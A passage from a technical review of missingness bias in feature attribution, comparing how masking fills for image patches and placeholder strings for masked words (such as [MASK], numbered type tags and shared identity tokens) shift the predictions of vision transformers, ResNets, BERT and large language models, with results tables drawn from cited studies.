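A vision transformer can leave patches out because each patch's token carries a code for its position, and the later layers accept any number of tokens. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a program can hide a quarter of them by deleting 49 tokens and passing on the other 147 with their position codes unchanged. If the outline of the lake cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, so the mask also removes a little of the duck. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a related method on models that take both images and text. They keep the tokens but prevent the model from attending to them.

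Discarding tokens from a transformer may still cause missingness bias, because the network has usually never processed an incomplete set of patches in training and the remaining position codes still show where the gap is. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that discarding tokens avoids this bias, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

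### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias, the shift that the mask itself causes, by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

MissingnessBias(f) = D_KL(P′ ‖ P) = Σ_c P′(c) · ln[P′(c) / P(c)]

Here f is the model, P(c) is the share of clean inputs for which it predicts class c, and P′(c) is the same share for masked inputs. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

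Suppose that a model reads 100 clean brain scans and answers "healthy" for 50 and "tumour" for 50. After random patches of the scans turn black, it answers "healthy" for 80 and "tumour" for 20. The bias is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the model answered "healthy" every time, the bias would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that is possible from an even start.

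Jain and colleagues, who introduced the term, instead measured the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ P′(c) · ln P′(c), which falls as predictions concentrate in a few classes. When the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the divergence equals ln K minus the entropy, so the two measures give the same information. In the example, the entropy is 0.500, so the divergence is again ln 2 − 0.500 = 0.193.

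Both measures use only totals, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If masking made the model label 25 of the tumours as healthy and 25 of the healthy brains as tumours, the totals would stay at 50 and 50 and the bias would be zero, although half the answers had changed.

The formula also doesn't separate the effect of the fill from the effect of losing content. If a random mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the resulting shift still counts towards the score. The problem grows as the mask hides more of the image. A model that sees one sixteenth of a scan may do best to give the more common answer nearly every time.

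### Crossword puzzles in photographs

Jain and colleagues tested the effect on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. For the ResNet they blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and for the transformer they dropped the matching tokens. They removed patches in random order, most important first, or least important first, using the same importance scores for both models.

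When half of the patches were black, the ResNet's predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. These errors are understandable, since scattered black squares look like a crossword. The transformer classified the masked photograph as "flatworm" or, in one case, "sea slug".

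The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first, which is hard to explain by lost content. To see whether the new predictions were at least close to the old ones, they measured the distance between the two classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's predictions had little to do with the photograph, while the transformer's were still related to it.

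None of the other fills removed the ResNet's bias. The data set's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias, but it also left information in the image. Very large patches did less damage than small ones, which fits the crossword explanation.

It is less clear how much of the transformer's advantage comes from dropping tokens. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches for the transformer too, it still had far less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. Much of the difference therefore comes from the kind of network. But black pixels can cause problems in transformers too. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) shows examples in which explanations of a vision transformer's prediction highlight the masked pixels, a problem that did not appear when generated content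 filled the same regions.

Missingness bias undermines attribution methods that work by hiding parts of the input. LIME, one of the best known, hides many random sets of regions, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model that gives each region a weight. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the highest-ranked patches agreed across colours only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would. Blacking out the highest-ranked patches also changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones. A researcher who used these scores to find a spurious cue would mostly be measuring the effect of the fill.

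Training on masked images can remove much of the problem. When the researchers trained new models on images with half of the patches missing, the ResNet kept its predictions far better under masking, and LIME's explanations became distinguishable from random ones. The transformer changed little. The retrained ResNet may rely on different things than the original, so it can't reliably show what an existing model relies on. This matters less when masking is used to remove spurious correlations, because the model then sees the fill throughout training.

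Jain and colleagues also applied the method to a question closer to spurious correlations. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs of everyday scenes and checked whether the models still predicted the same other objects. The transformer's predictions were more consistent than the ResNet's, so a change in the ResNet's predictions is weaker evidence that it had relied on the people.

### Masking inside a convolutional network

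Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to give convolutional networks something like the transformer's ability to leave patches out. Their method, layer masking, requires no retraining. It carries the mask through the network alongside the image and applies it at every layer.

Before each filter runs, the program fills a narrow strip inside the mask with values from the visible side. A hidden pixel that touches visible pixels of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gets their average, 0.7. The next pixel inward gets the average of the neighbours that now have values, and so on until the strip is as wide as the filter. At the edge of the duck, the simple subtraction filter would now output roughly 0 instead of 0.7. The program then updates the mask, marking an output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position. Near the end, the network would normally average its responses over the whole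 image, but the program includes only those from the visible part.

Layer masking still fills the gap in a sense, since it extends the visible surroundings into it. But it uses no values from the hidden region and creates no sharp boundary.

The researchers tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet while hiding more and more patches of each image. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches hidden, which works like an average accuracy across all those shares.

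| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With black or grey, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most important ones first. If only lost content mattered, the reverse would be true. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the most important patches tend to lie together, while random ones are scattered and look like a maze. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first did more damage, as expected. The area under the entropy curve for random removal is consistent with these results, at 2.574 for black, 3.289 for grey and 5.651 for layer masking.

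LIME also gave better explanations with layer masking. On 512 images, the researchers greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest and measured the model's accuracy, which drops further when the patches matter more to the model. Accuracy was 70.1% when LIME had used black to produce its ranking, 60.9% when it had used grey and 33.4% when it had used layer masking.

Two further scores measured how well the highlighted patches matched the object's outline, and layer masking did best on both. These scores are less useful for finding spurious correlations. If a network recognises ducks by the lake around them, a correct explanation should highlight the lake and would therefore score badly.

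In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a ResNet handled grey masks much better when its training images included grey patches. But Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the mask's shape could still reveal the hidden object, so training with a fill doesn't necessarily teach a model to ignore the mask.

### MCal: correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's answers instead of changing the fill or the model. Their main example is a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant patches, the answer changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Over many scans, the answers shift towards "healthy" even when the mask avoids the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

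The method, MCal, starts from pairs of clean and masked copies of the same input. For each masked copy, the model produces a list of raw class scores z, known as logits. MCal transforms them into

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a matrix and b a list of constants. It chooses W and b to make the corrected scores for the masked copy predict the class that the model gave to the clean one. Suppose the masked scan scores 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.6 for "healthy", so that the model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.35. If MCal has learned to add 0.5 to the first score and subtract 0.5 from the second, they become 1.5 and 1.1, and the probability of "tumour" rises to 0.60.

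The fitting problem is convex, so any minimum the program finds is the best possible. It involves six numbers for two classes but would involve about a million for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that the correction could then overfit. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking, because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing.

MCal was tested on three kinds of medical data. The tests on images used a vision transformer and masked regions with black patches. The tests on exam questions used the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The tests on tables of patient measurements used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and replaced values with the column's average. The table below gives the missingness bias multiplied by 1,000, averaged over levels of masking.

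| Data | Unmodified | Other fill | Retrained | Built-in support | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI (scans) | 118 | 151 | 0.67 | 140 | 116 | 127 | 7.43 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 170 | 97.0 | 26.7 | 150 | 165 | 202 | 8.82 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue images) | 187 | 420 | 21.9 | 154 | 186 | 166 | 4.29 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 161 | 150 | 170 | 26.8 | 157 | 94.8 | 0.94 |
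| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 189 | 259 | 152 | 140 | 781 | 113 | 9.01 |
| PhysioNet (patient records) | 117 | 120 | 5.59 | 81.4 | 117 | 119 | 5.01 |
| Breast Cancer (cell measurements) | 102 | 144 | 5.68 | 213 | 102 | 108 | 0.02 |
| CTG (foetal heart recordings) | 106 | 70.2 | 6.61 | 285 | 106 | 92.0 | 3.35 |

"Other fill" means using the average colour for images, deleting the words in text, and using the average value for tables. It made the bias worse on five of the eight data sets. On the breast tissue images, the average colour produced more than twice as much bias as black, so it is not reliably safer.

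Retraining on masked inputs was the best method for brain scans and came close to MCal on PhysioNet. It hardly helped with the exam questions, and the bias rose slightly on MedQA.

"Built-in support" means that the model has its own way of handling missing content. The vision transformer and Llama used an attention mask that hides the missing patches or words. XGBoost has a rule for sending missing values down a particular branch at each split in a decision tree. With this rule, the bias doubled on the cell measurements and rose to 2.7 times its original level on the heart recordings. This is probably because XGBoost uses gaps in the training data to learn which branch to choose, and without such gaps it has no basis for choosing a sensible one.

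On brain scans, attention masking in transformers gave a higher bias than black patches (140 compared with 118), and it helped only a little on the other two image sets. This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit that Jain and colleagues found on ImageNet. It may be partly because the bias formula also counts the effect of hiding tumours, which no removal method can avoid. Brain scans also have black backgrounds, so black patches may be less unusual in them than in photographs.

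The table's figure of 781 for temperature scaling on MedMCQA looks like an error. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number, which cannot change which score is largest, so its bias should equal that of the unmodified model, as it does on all three tabular datasets. It is also puzzling that the "unmodified" and "other fill" results differ on tabular data, since Sridhar and colleagues describe the same average-value fill for both.

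MCal has the lowest bias on seven of the eight data sets, but the comparison favours it. At the best values of b, the average corrected probability of each class equals that class's share of the clean predictions in the fitting data, which is close to what the bias formula measures. MCal also gets a separate correction for each level of masking, so it can match the shares at every level, while the retrained model learned from inputs with half of their features missing on average. The low scores therefore do not show that MCal fixed individual predictions equally well, though other results give some support for MCal. Accuracy under masking was at least as good with MCal as without it on the three data sets for which the paper plots it, and LIME's explanations of the brain scan model improved.

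Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, because a linear correction of the outputs, MCal, removes most of it. This is plausible for a classifier with a few classes that is biased towards one of them. It is less clear for the ResNet that predicts "crossword puzzle", since the correction works only if the original scores still contain some information about the right answer, and they did not test MCal on ImageNet.

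MCal could also mislead a test for spurious correlations, because it learns to reproduce the model's prediction on the unmasked image whatever the mask covers. If the mask covers the duck, MCal learns to recover "waterbird" from what is left, including the lake. If a researcher then found that the lake alone produced "waterbird", the result would partly reflect MCal's correction, not just the original model's reliance on the lake.

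### Fills that look real

If black patches cause trouble because they look unlike anything in the training data, a realistic fill should reduce it. In *Falcon*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) measured how much more realistic a fill can be. They had 7,000 X-ray scans of baggage containing inert parts of dismantled explosive devices, and made extra versions with one or more parts removed. Their program covered each removed part with background texture from the same scan. For comparison, they also made versions with the removed parts' pixels set to zero.

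They then measured how much each set of edited scans differed from real scans they had set aside. The main score, DINO-FID, compares the average and spread of the internal features that a neural network called DINO computes for each set. Because any two sets differ a little, the researchers also compared real scans with other real scans. Lower scores are better on every measure.

| Comparison with real scans | DINO-FID | DINO-KID | Brightness difference | Boundary gap |
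|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real scans | 4.08 | 1.21 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Part replaced with zero | 32.74 | 19.86 | 0.094 | 0.486 |
| Part covered with texture | 6.72 | 2.94 | 0.023 | 0.061 |

DINO-KID also compares the features, and the boundary gap measures how abruptly the image changes at the edge of the mask. On the main score, zero-filled scans were about eight times as far from real scans as real scans were from each other, while textured scans were 1.6 times as far. The boundary gap of the textured scans was still about twice that of real ones, so a network might learn to detect the edits even if a person would not. These scores measure appearance, so they don't show how much less a classifier's predictions shift when texture replaces zero.

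Filling a masked region with borrowed texture suits an image of a cluttered suitcase, where the background looks similar throughout. The area behind a duck may require inpainting, in which a generative model invents content to fit the surroundings. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that inpainting keeps the edited image close to the training data and gives more natural explanations than plain masks do.

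But filling the masked region with natural-looking content can restore what the mask removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a generative model asked to fill in a dog's missing snout may draw another snout. The same could happen to the lake, since a model that has learned that ducks sit on water is likely to put the water back, and the spurious cue with it.

If the generative model replaces the lake with a meadow, it introduces a new cue. A classifier that associates grass with landbirds may change its answer because of the meadow, so the researcher cannot tell whether it had relied on the water. Filling the region with a patch of another photograph carries the same risk. A grey shape is less natural, but it isn't evidence for a landbird unless the classifier has learned to associate the two.

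Realistic fills may also matter less in training than in testing. *Semantic Flip* (2026) trains a component to refuse questions about objects that aren't visible in a scene, using examples made by erasing an object from an image. Filling the erased region with an inpainting model called LaMa gave the best F1 score, about 0.74, but filling it with the image's average colour reached 0.714 and random noise reached 0.674.

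Even that ranking depends on the measure. With the average colour, the component caught 83% of the cases it should have refused but wrongly refused almost half of the others. With noise, it was right about 67% of the time in both groups, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for the two groups, was slightly higher (0.674 compared with 0.668).

*Semantic Flip* takes the small differences between fills as evidence that the component learned to detect missing objects rather than traces of inpainting. These small differences do suggest that LaMa's own traces are not essential, but they cannot rule out a cue that all the fills share, because every version of the training data alters the same region within the same outline.

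## What replaces a masked word and how language models respond

A program that removes "Spielberg" from a review can join the remaining text, whereas removing a lake from an image leaves a hole that usually has to be filled. More often, the program replaces the word with another string, and the choice of string determines how much other information the model loses along with the name.

### Seven ways to replace a name

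The invented sentence "Spielberg made this film, and Spielberg still outdoes Lucas" mentions one director twice and another once. The table shows what each replacement keeps.

| Replacement | Rewritten sentence | Grammar | Position of other words | Entity type | Which mentions match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | made this film, and still outdoes | Lost | Shifted | Lost | Lost |
| [MASK] | [MASK] made this film, and [MASK] still outdoes [MASK] | Mostly kept | Kept, with one [MASK] per token | Lost | Lost |
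| Generic marker | [REDACTED] made this film, and [REDACTED] still outdoes [REDACTED] | Mostly kept | Roughly kept | Lost | Lost |
| Type label | [PERSON] made this film, and [PERSON] still outdoes [PERSON] | Mostly kept | Roughly kept | Kept | Lost |
| Numbered type tag | PERSON1 made this film, and PERSON1 still outdoes PERSON2 | Mostly kept | Roughly kept | Kept | Kept |
| Random string | Xq71Lp made this film, and Xq71Lp still outdoes Rv40Tz | Mostly kept | Roughly kept | Lost | Kept |
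| Plausible substitute | Hartley made this film, and Hartley still outdoes Moreno | Kept | Roughly kept | Kept | Kept |

"Lost" means only that the replacement itself doesn't supply the information. A reader can still guess from "made this film" that the first [REDACTED] is probably a person, but they can't tell from "[PERSON] still outdoes [PERSON]" which director is better.

Numbered tags identify people consistently only if the program recognises when different names refer to the same person. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, warn that their program generally gives "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different tags. Similarly, "Steven Spielberg" and "Spielberg" could become PERSON1 and PERSON2, so a review of one director would seem to compare two directors.

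Tags fit into English sentences fairly well because English names rarely change form. In Russian, a surname's ending depends on its role in the sentence, and a tag has no ending. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested a program that replaces personal data with placeholders, sends the document to a language model and restores the data in the answer. The program correctly restored at least 99% of the placeholders in UK English but only 94.6% of those for names in Russian, mainly because it produced the wrong forms of surnames.

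A plausible substitute reads most naturally, but it may have associations of its own. If the program replaces "Spielberg" with the name of a director whose films usually get bad reviews, it swaps one spurious cue for another.

### Why [MASK] is familiar only in pretraining

BERT processes [MASK] many times before fine-tuning. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens in each passage. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged. In a 200-token passage, the model predicts 30 tokens, of which 24 are replaced with [MASK], three are replaced with random tokens and three stay the same.

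The reviews used for fine-tuning, unlike the pretraining text, contain no [MASK] tokens. Devlin and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by leaving some of the chosen tokens unmasked during pretraining. The mismatch matters again when a researcher gives the fine-tuned classifier a review with masked words. The output layer added for fine-tuning was never trained on such reviews. Fine-tuning also adjusts the rest of the network, so BERT may no longer process [MASK] as it did before.

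Most generative models, including the GPT series, learn by predicting the next token from the ones before it, so their pretraining doesn't use [MASK] as a special token, and they process it as ordinary text. Such a model may have seen "[MASK]" in articles about BERT and may well infer that a word is missing, but it hasn't been systematically trained to treat the string as a gap.

### Five replacements compared in BERT and RoBERTa

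Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) use an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* to show why unfamiliar placeholders are a problem. Suppose a researcher trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then masks each word to measure its importance. Every masked input is the same lone [MASK], which never appeared in the labelled data, so the model's prediction depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random initialisation.

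For example, suppose a model assigns "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive and [MASK] a probability of 0.50. The importance of "wonderful" is the difference, 0.45. A model trained from a different random start might assign [MASK] 0.90, which would reduce the importance to 0.05 even though both models had learned the same thing about "wonderful".

To compare replacement methods, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI, which contains sentence pairs similar to MNLI's, and on SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for every method, so they attributed any difference in accuracy to the method.

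| Method | What the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | [MASK] in place of each removed token | Among the best two |
| Attention mask | All the tokens, but it cannot attend to the removed ones | Among the best two |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the token's embedding | Up to 10.45 points below [MASK] |
| Averaging over substitutes | Versions with the gaps filled by a language model, whose predictions are combined | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

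[MASK] probably did well because it was familiar from pretraining. The poor result from averaging over substitutes is more surprising, since the filled-in sentences should look the most natural. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar to the model, but accuracy can also drop because a fluent sentence misleads the model. For example, if most of a review is missing, a language model may fill the gaps with praise the reviewer never wrote.

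The choice of method mattered much less once the models had trained on masked text. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Training on these copies raised BERT's accuracy on masked SNLI inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the four methods they tried. Across six data sets, it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average.

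Training on masked text also changed how important words seemed to be. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. The average reduction was 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for those trained on masked text. Missingness bias probably accounted for some of the 56-point reduction, though training on masked text also teaches a model to work with fewer words.

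This training may do harm if the data contain a spurious correlation. A masked copy that keeps one word in twenty will sometimes lose "wonderful" and keep "Spielberg", which encourages the model to rely on the name.

In the tests of missingness bias by Sridhar and colleagues described earlier, neither deleting a word nor replacing it with a placeholder was reliably better for the generative model Llama.

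### Numbered tags in five large language models

Privacy research, where masking text is common, has tested placeholders on a larger scale than research on spurious correlations has. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions and tasks from eleven benchmarks, both in their original form and with names and other identifying details masked. The masking program mostly used numbered type tags, so "London" became LOC-1 throughout a text and "Berlin" became LOC-2. It restored the original names in the models' answers before scoring them.

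The table gives the scores before and after masking.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.84 → 0.79 | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
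| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 0.87 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic subjects) | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.55 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
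| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.53 → 0.31 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.39 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.74 |
| WMT 2014 (English to German) | 0.30 → 0.27 | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.27 |

Most scores fell by a few hundredths, but RGB scores fell by 0.22 to 0.48. The number of masked names doesn't explain the larger drop. An RGB input mentions about 79 entities on average and a MuSR input about 67, yet MuSR scores hardly changed. Across the benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop in score and either the number of entities or the length of the input.

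A better explanation may be that the two benchmarks use names differently. MuSR uses invented stories such as murder mysteries, in which a suspect can be called PERSON-1 without changing the solution. RGB contains questions about real events, and the answer is often a name. The model has to choose among about 35 entities and reproduce the right tag exactly, or the program can't restore the name. Some of the lost points may therefore come from failed restoration.

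On TruthfulQA, four of the five models scored higher with masking, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.01 lower. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names can trigger false associations memorised in training, and that masking removes this trigger, which would make the names something like a spurious cue. The evidence is modest because only Llama's gain of 0.08 is clearly larger than chance would explain in a sample of 500 questions. This comparison treats the two sets of answers as independent samples.

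The researchers also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, because Qwen's average score fell by 6.9 points out of 100 and Teuken's by only 2.3. But Teuken began with a much lower average, which included a score of zero on ARC that couldn't fall further. As a share of the original average, the drops are much closer, about 10% for Qwen and 8% for Teuken.

### What went wrong in individual answers

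In several of the paper's examples, the tags covered words that the answer depended on. One was a TruthfulQA question about which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. With "Europe" replaced by LOC-4, the model answered with "COUNTRY NAME" in angle brackets, a placeholder the program hadn't created and so couldn't restore. Beskorovainyi found that a newer small model, qwen3.5:9b, also invented placeholders, though gemma4:12b did not in the final test.

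Another question stated that the euro had risen from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what this implied. The program replaced both amounts with tags, and the model concluded that the euro had lost value. This is a label-removing mask because the question can't be answered without the amounts, so the wrong answer doesn't suggest that the model normally relies on irrelevant content.

Masking can also change the answer options. In a medical question about an infertile man, three of the four options became PROD-1, PROD-2 and PROD-3, leaving "microtubule monomeric protein" as the only meaningful one. The model favoured it. Deußer and colleagues present this as a lucky correct answer, but it was option A and their printed reference answer is C, so the score appears to be wrong.

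The program did not always use tags. In the same question, it replaced "his wife" with the invented name "Azalea Kahler", and in a question about a Mars rover it replaced "NASA" with "TerraSource". The results in the table therefore come from a mixture of tags and plausible substitutes.

The rover question also shows how the scoring could produce a false effect. Before masking, the model gave the correct letter followed by the text of the option, and received no credit. After masking, it gave only the letter and received full credit.

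### Whether identity and type matter

Deußer and colleagues compared several replacements using GPT-4o mini on MedQA, MuSR and RGB. On MuSR, numbered tags scored 0.70 in the results table, the same as the original text. Type labels such as [CITY] scored 0.58 and redaction scored 0.52, as one would expect if the model needs to tell the suspects apart. Random strings and partial masks, such as "Lo" followed by asterisks for "London", generally did about as well as numbered tags or slightly worse, although partial masks did badly on RGB.

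The comparison is slightly biased against type labels and redaction. If the right answer is a name and the model replies "[REDACTED]", the program cannot determine which name the reply refers to, so the model can lose the point even if it understood the text.

Scores were about the same whether the model got a short notice about the masking, a long one or none. Both notices explained that the text was anonymised and that some context might be missing.

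All five models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these effects may differ in size in newer ones. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the somewhat newer GPT-4.1 in three systems that store facts from a user's conversations and later answer questions about them. It compared a row of asterisks, untyped numbered tags such as MASK_1 and typed numbered tags such as EMAIL_1. The table gives percent accuracy on 615 questions.

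| Memory system | Original text | Asterisks | Untyped numbered tags | Typed numbered tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| Memobase | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 37.9 |

Stating the type raised scores by four to five points. Numbering appears to have raised them far more, but the asterisks were also at a disadvantage because no program restored the hidden values in the answers. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, where restoration should matter less, asterisks still lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points, untyped tags by 3 to 9, and typed tags by less than 2.

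These losses are far smaller than those on RGB, probably because the questions concern facts the user mentioned in conversation. A model can answer that PERSON_1's address is ADDRESS_1 without the real name or address. These results do not show how the strongest current models would handle questions about the wider world.

### Training a model on tagged text

The models in these tests had to interpret tags they had rarely encountered. Cohen and colleagues instead trained small language models from scratch on text in which a name recogniser had replaced each name with a numbered tag indicating its type. They aimed to stop the models from memorising facts about named people and places, so that the models would rely on the text they were given.

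The tagged models memorised far less. One with 1.7 billion parameters answered 3.9% of questions on the LAMA benchmark correctly without supporting text, compared with 34.7% for the same model trained on ordinary text. With supporting text, the tagged model answered 48.5% correctly and the ordinary one 43.2%.

Cohen and colleagues then tested whether other replacements would work as well. On questions with retrieved passages, a model trained on ordinary text scored 35.7. Random masking raised this to 36.9, and replacing each name with a random name of the same type raised it to 38.1. Numbered tags raised it to 44.9. The random names kept the grammar and the type but did not show which mentions matched, which may be why they helped less.

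Part of the gain may simply come from the tags marking possible answers, because the models trained on tags were also tested on tagged questions and passages. A question beginning with "who" probably has an answer labelled PERSON, so the model has fewer candidates to choose from.

The models didn't become dependent on the tags. When the researchers gave one model ordinary text without tags, its fact-checking score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, and its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than two points.

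### Tags compared with plausible substitutes

Whether a realistic name works better than a tag depends on the task. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) compares a name recogniser's output on masked cardiology texts with its output on the originals. The agreement rate was 0.611 with plausible substitutes and 0.004 with type labels. This gap reveals little about whether the text kept its meaning, because the recogniser never identified "[PERSON]" as a name. On a measure of usefulness for whole documents, substitutes lowered the score by 0.072 and type labels by 0.038.

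Placeholders can cause a similar problem in training. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports that name recognisers trained on text with [PERSON] in place of names work poorly on ordinary text. They presumably learn to look for the placeholder. A sentiment classifier is less likely to have this problem, because its task is not to find the masked words.

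Substitutes may also hide the original more reliably. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a language model recovered 1.53% of the values hidden behind placeholders and none of those hidden behind plausible substitutes. A placeholder shows that something is missing, and the context sometimes reveals what it was. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that "the 44th President" identifies someone without naming him. A review that masks "Spielberg" but mentions "the director of Jaws" still contains the cue.

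### One shared token for all identity terms

In some tasks, researchers want a model to ignore which group a text mentions. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. One gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Words such as "gay" often appear in abusive comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

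Garg and colleagues tried replacing every identity term on a list with the same token, IDENTITY, a method they call blindness. To measure its effect, they swapped the identity terms in a comment and averaged the change in the classifier's score:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

Here f(x) is the probability that comment x is toxic. The ordinary classifier gives "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" gives scores of 0.02, 0.28 and 0.46. These differ from the original score by 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52, an average gap of 0.73.

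With the shared token, all four sentences become "Some people are IDENTITY", so the gap must be zero. On real non-toxic comments, the gap fell from 0.140 to zero for the 35 terms on the list. But for 12 terms the researchers had left off the list, it hardly changed, from 0.091 to 0.090.

Equal scores can still be high. The table compares blindness with counterfactual logit pairing, which keeps the words and adds a penalty during training when swapping one identity term for another changes the classifier's output.

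| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian (term not on the list) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Blindness, which replaces different words with one shared token, made "Some people are straight" count as toxic at the usual threshold of 0.5. The token evidently took on the combined associations of all the words it replaced, and it scored 0.54 for toxicity on its own. A token that replaced every director's name could similarly become associated with positive reviews if reviews that name a director are more often positive than reviews that don't.

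The shared token also removes information that sometimes determines the correct label. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", but after masking, the classifier receives the same sentence for both. Garg and colleagues looked for this effect with logit pairing, which also makes the classifier ignore identity terms. They found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the modified one missed. For 27 of these, one of the researchers judged that the label depended on which group the comment mentioned.

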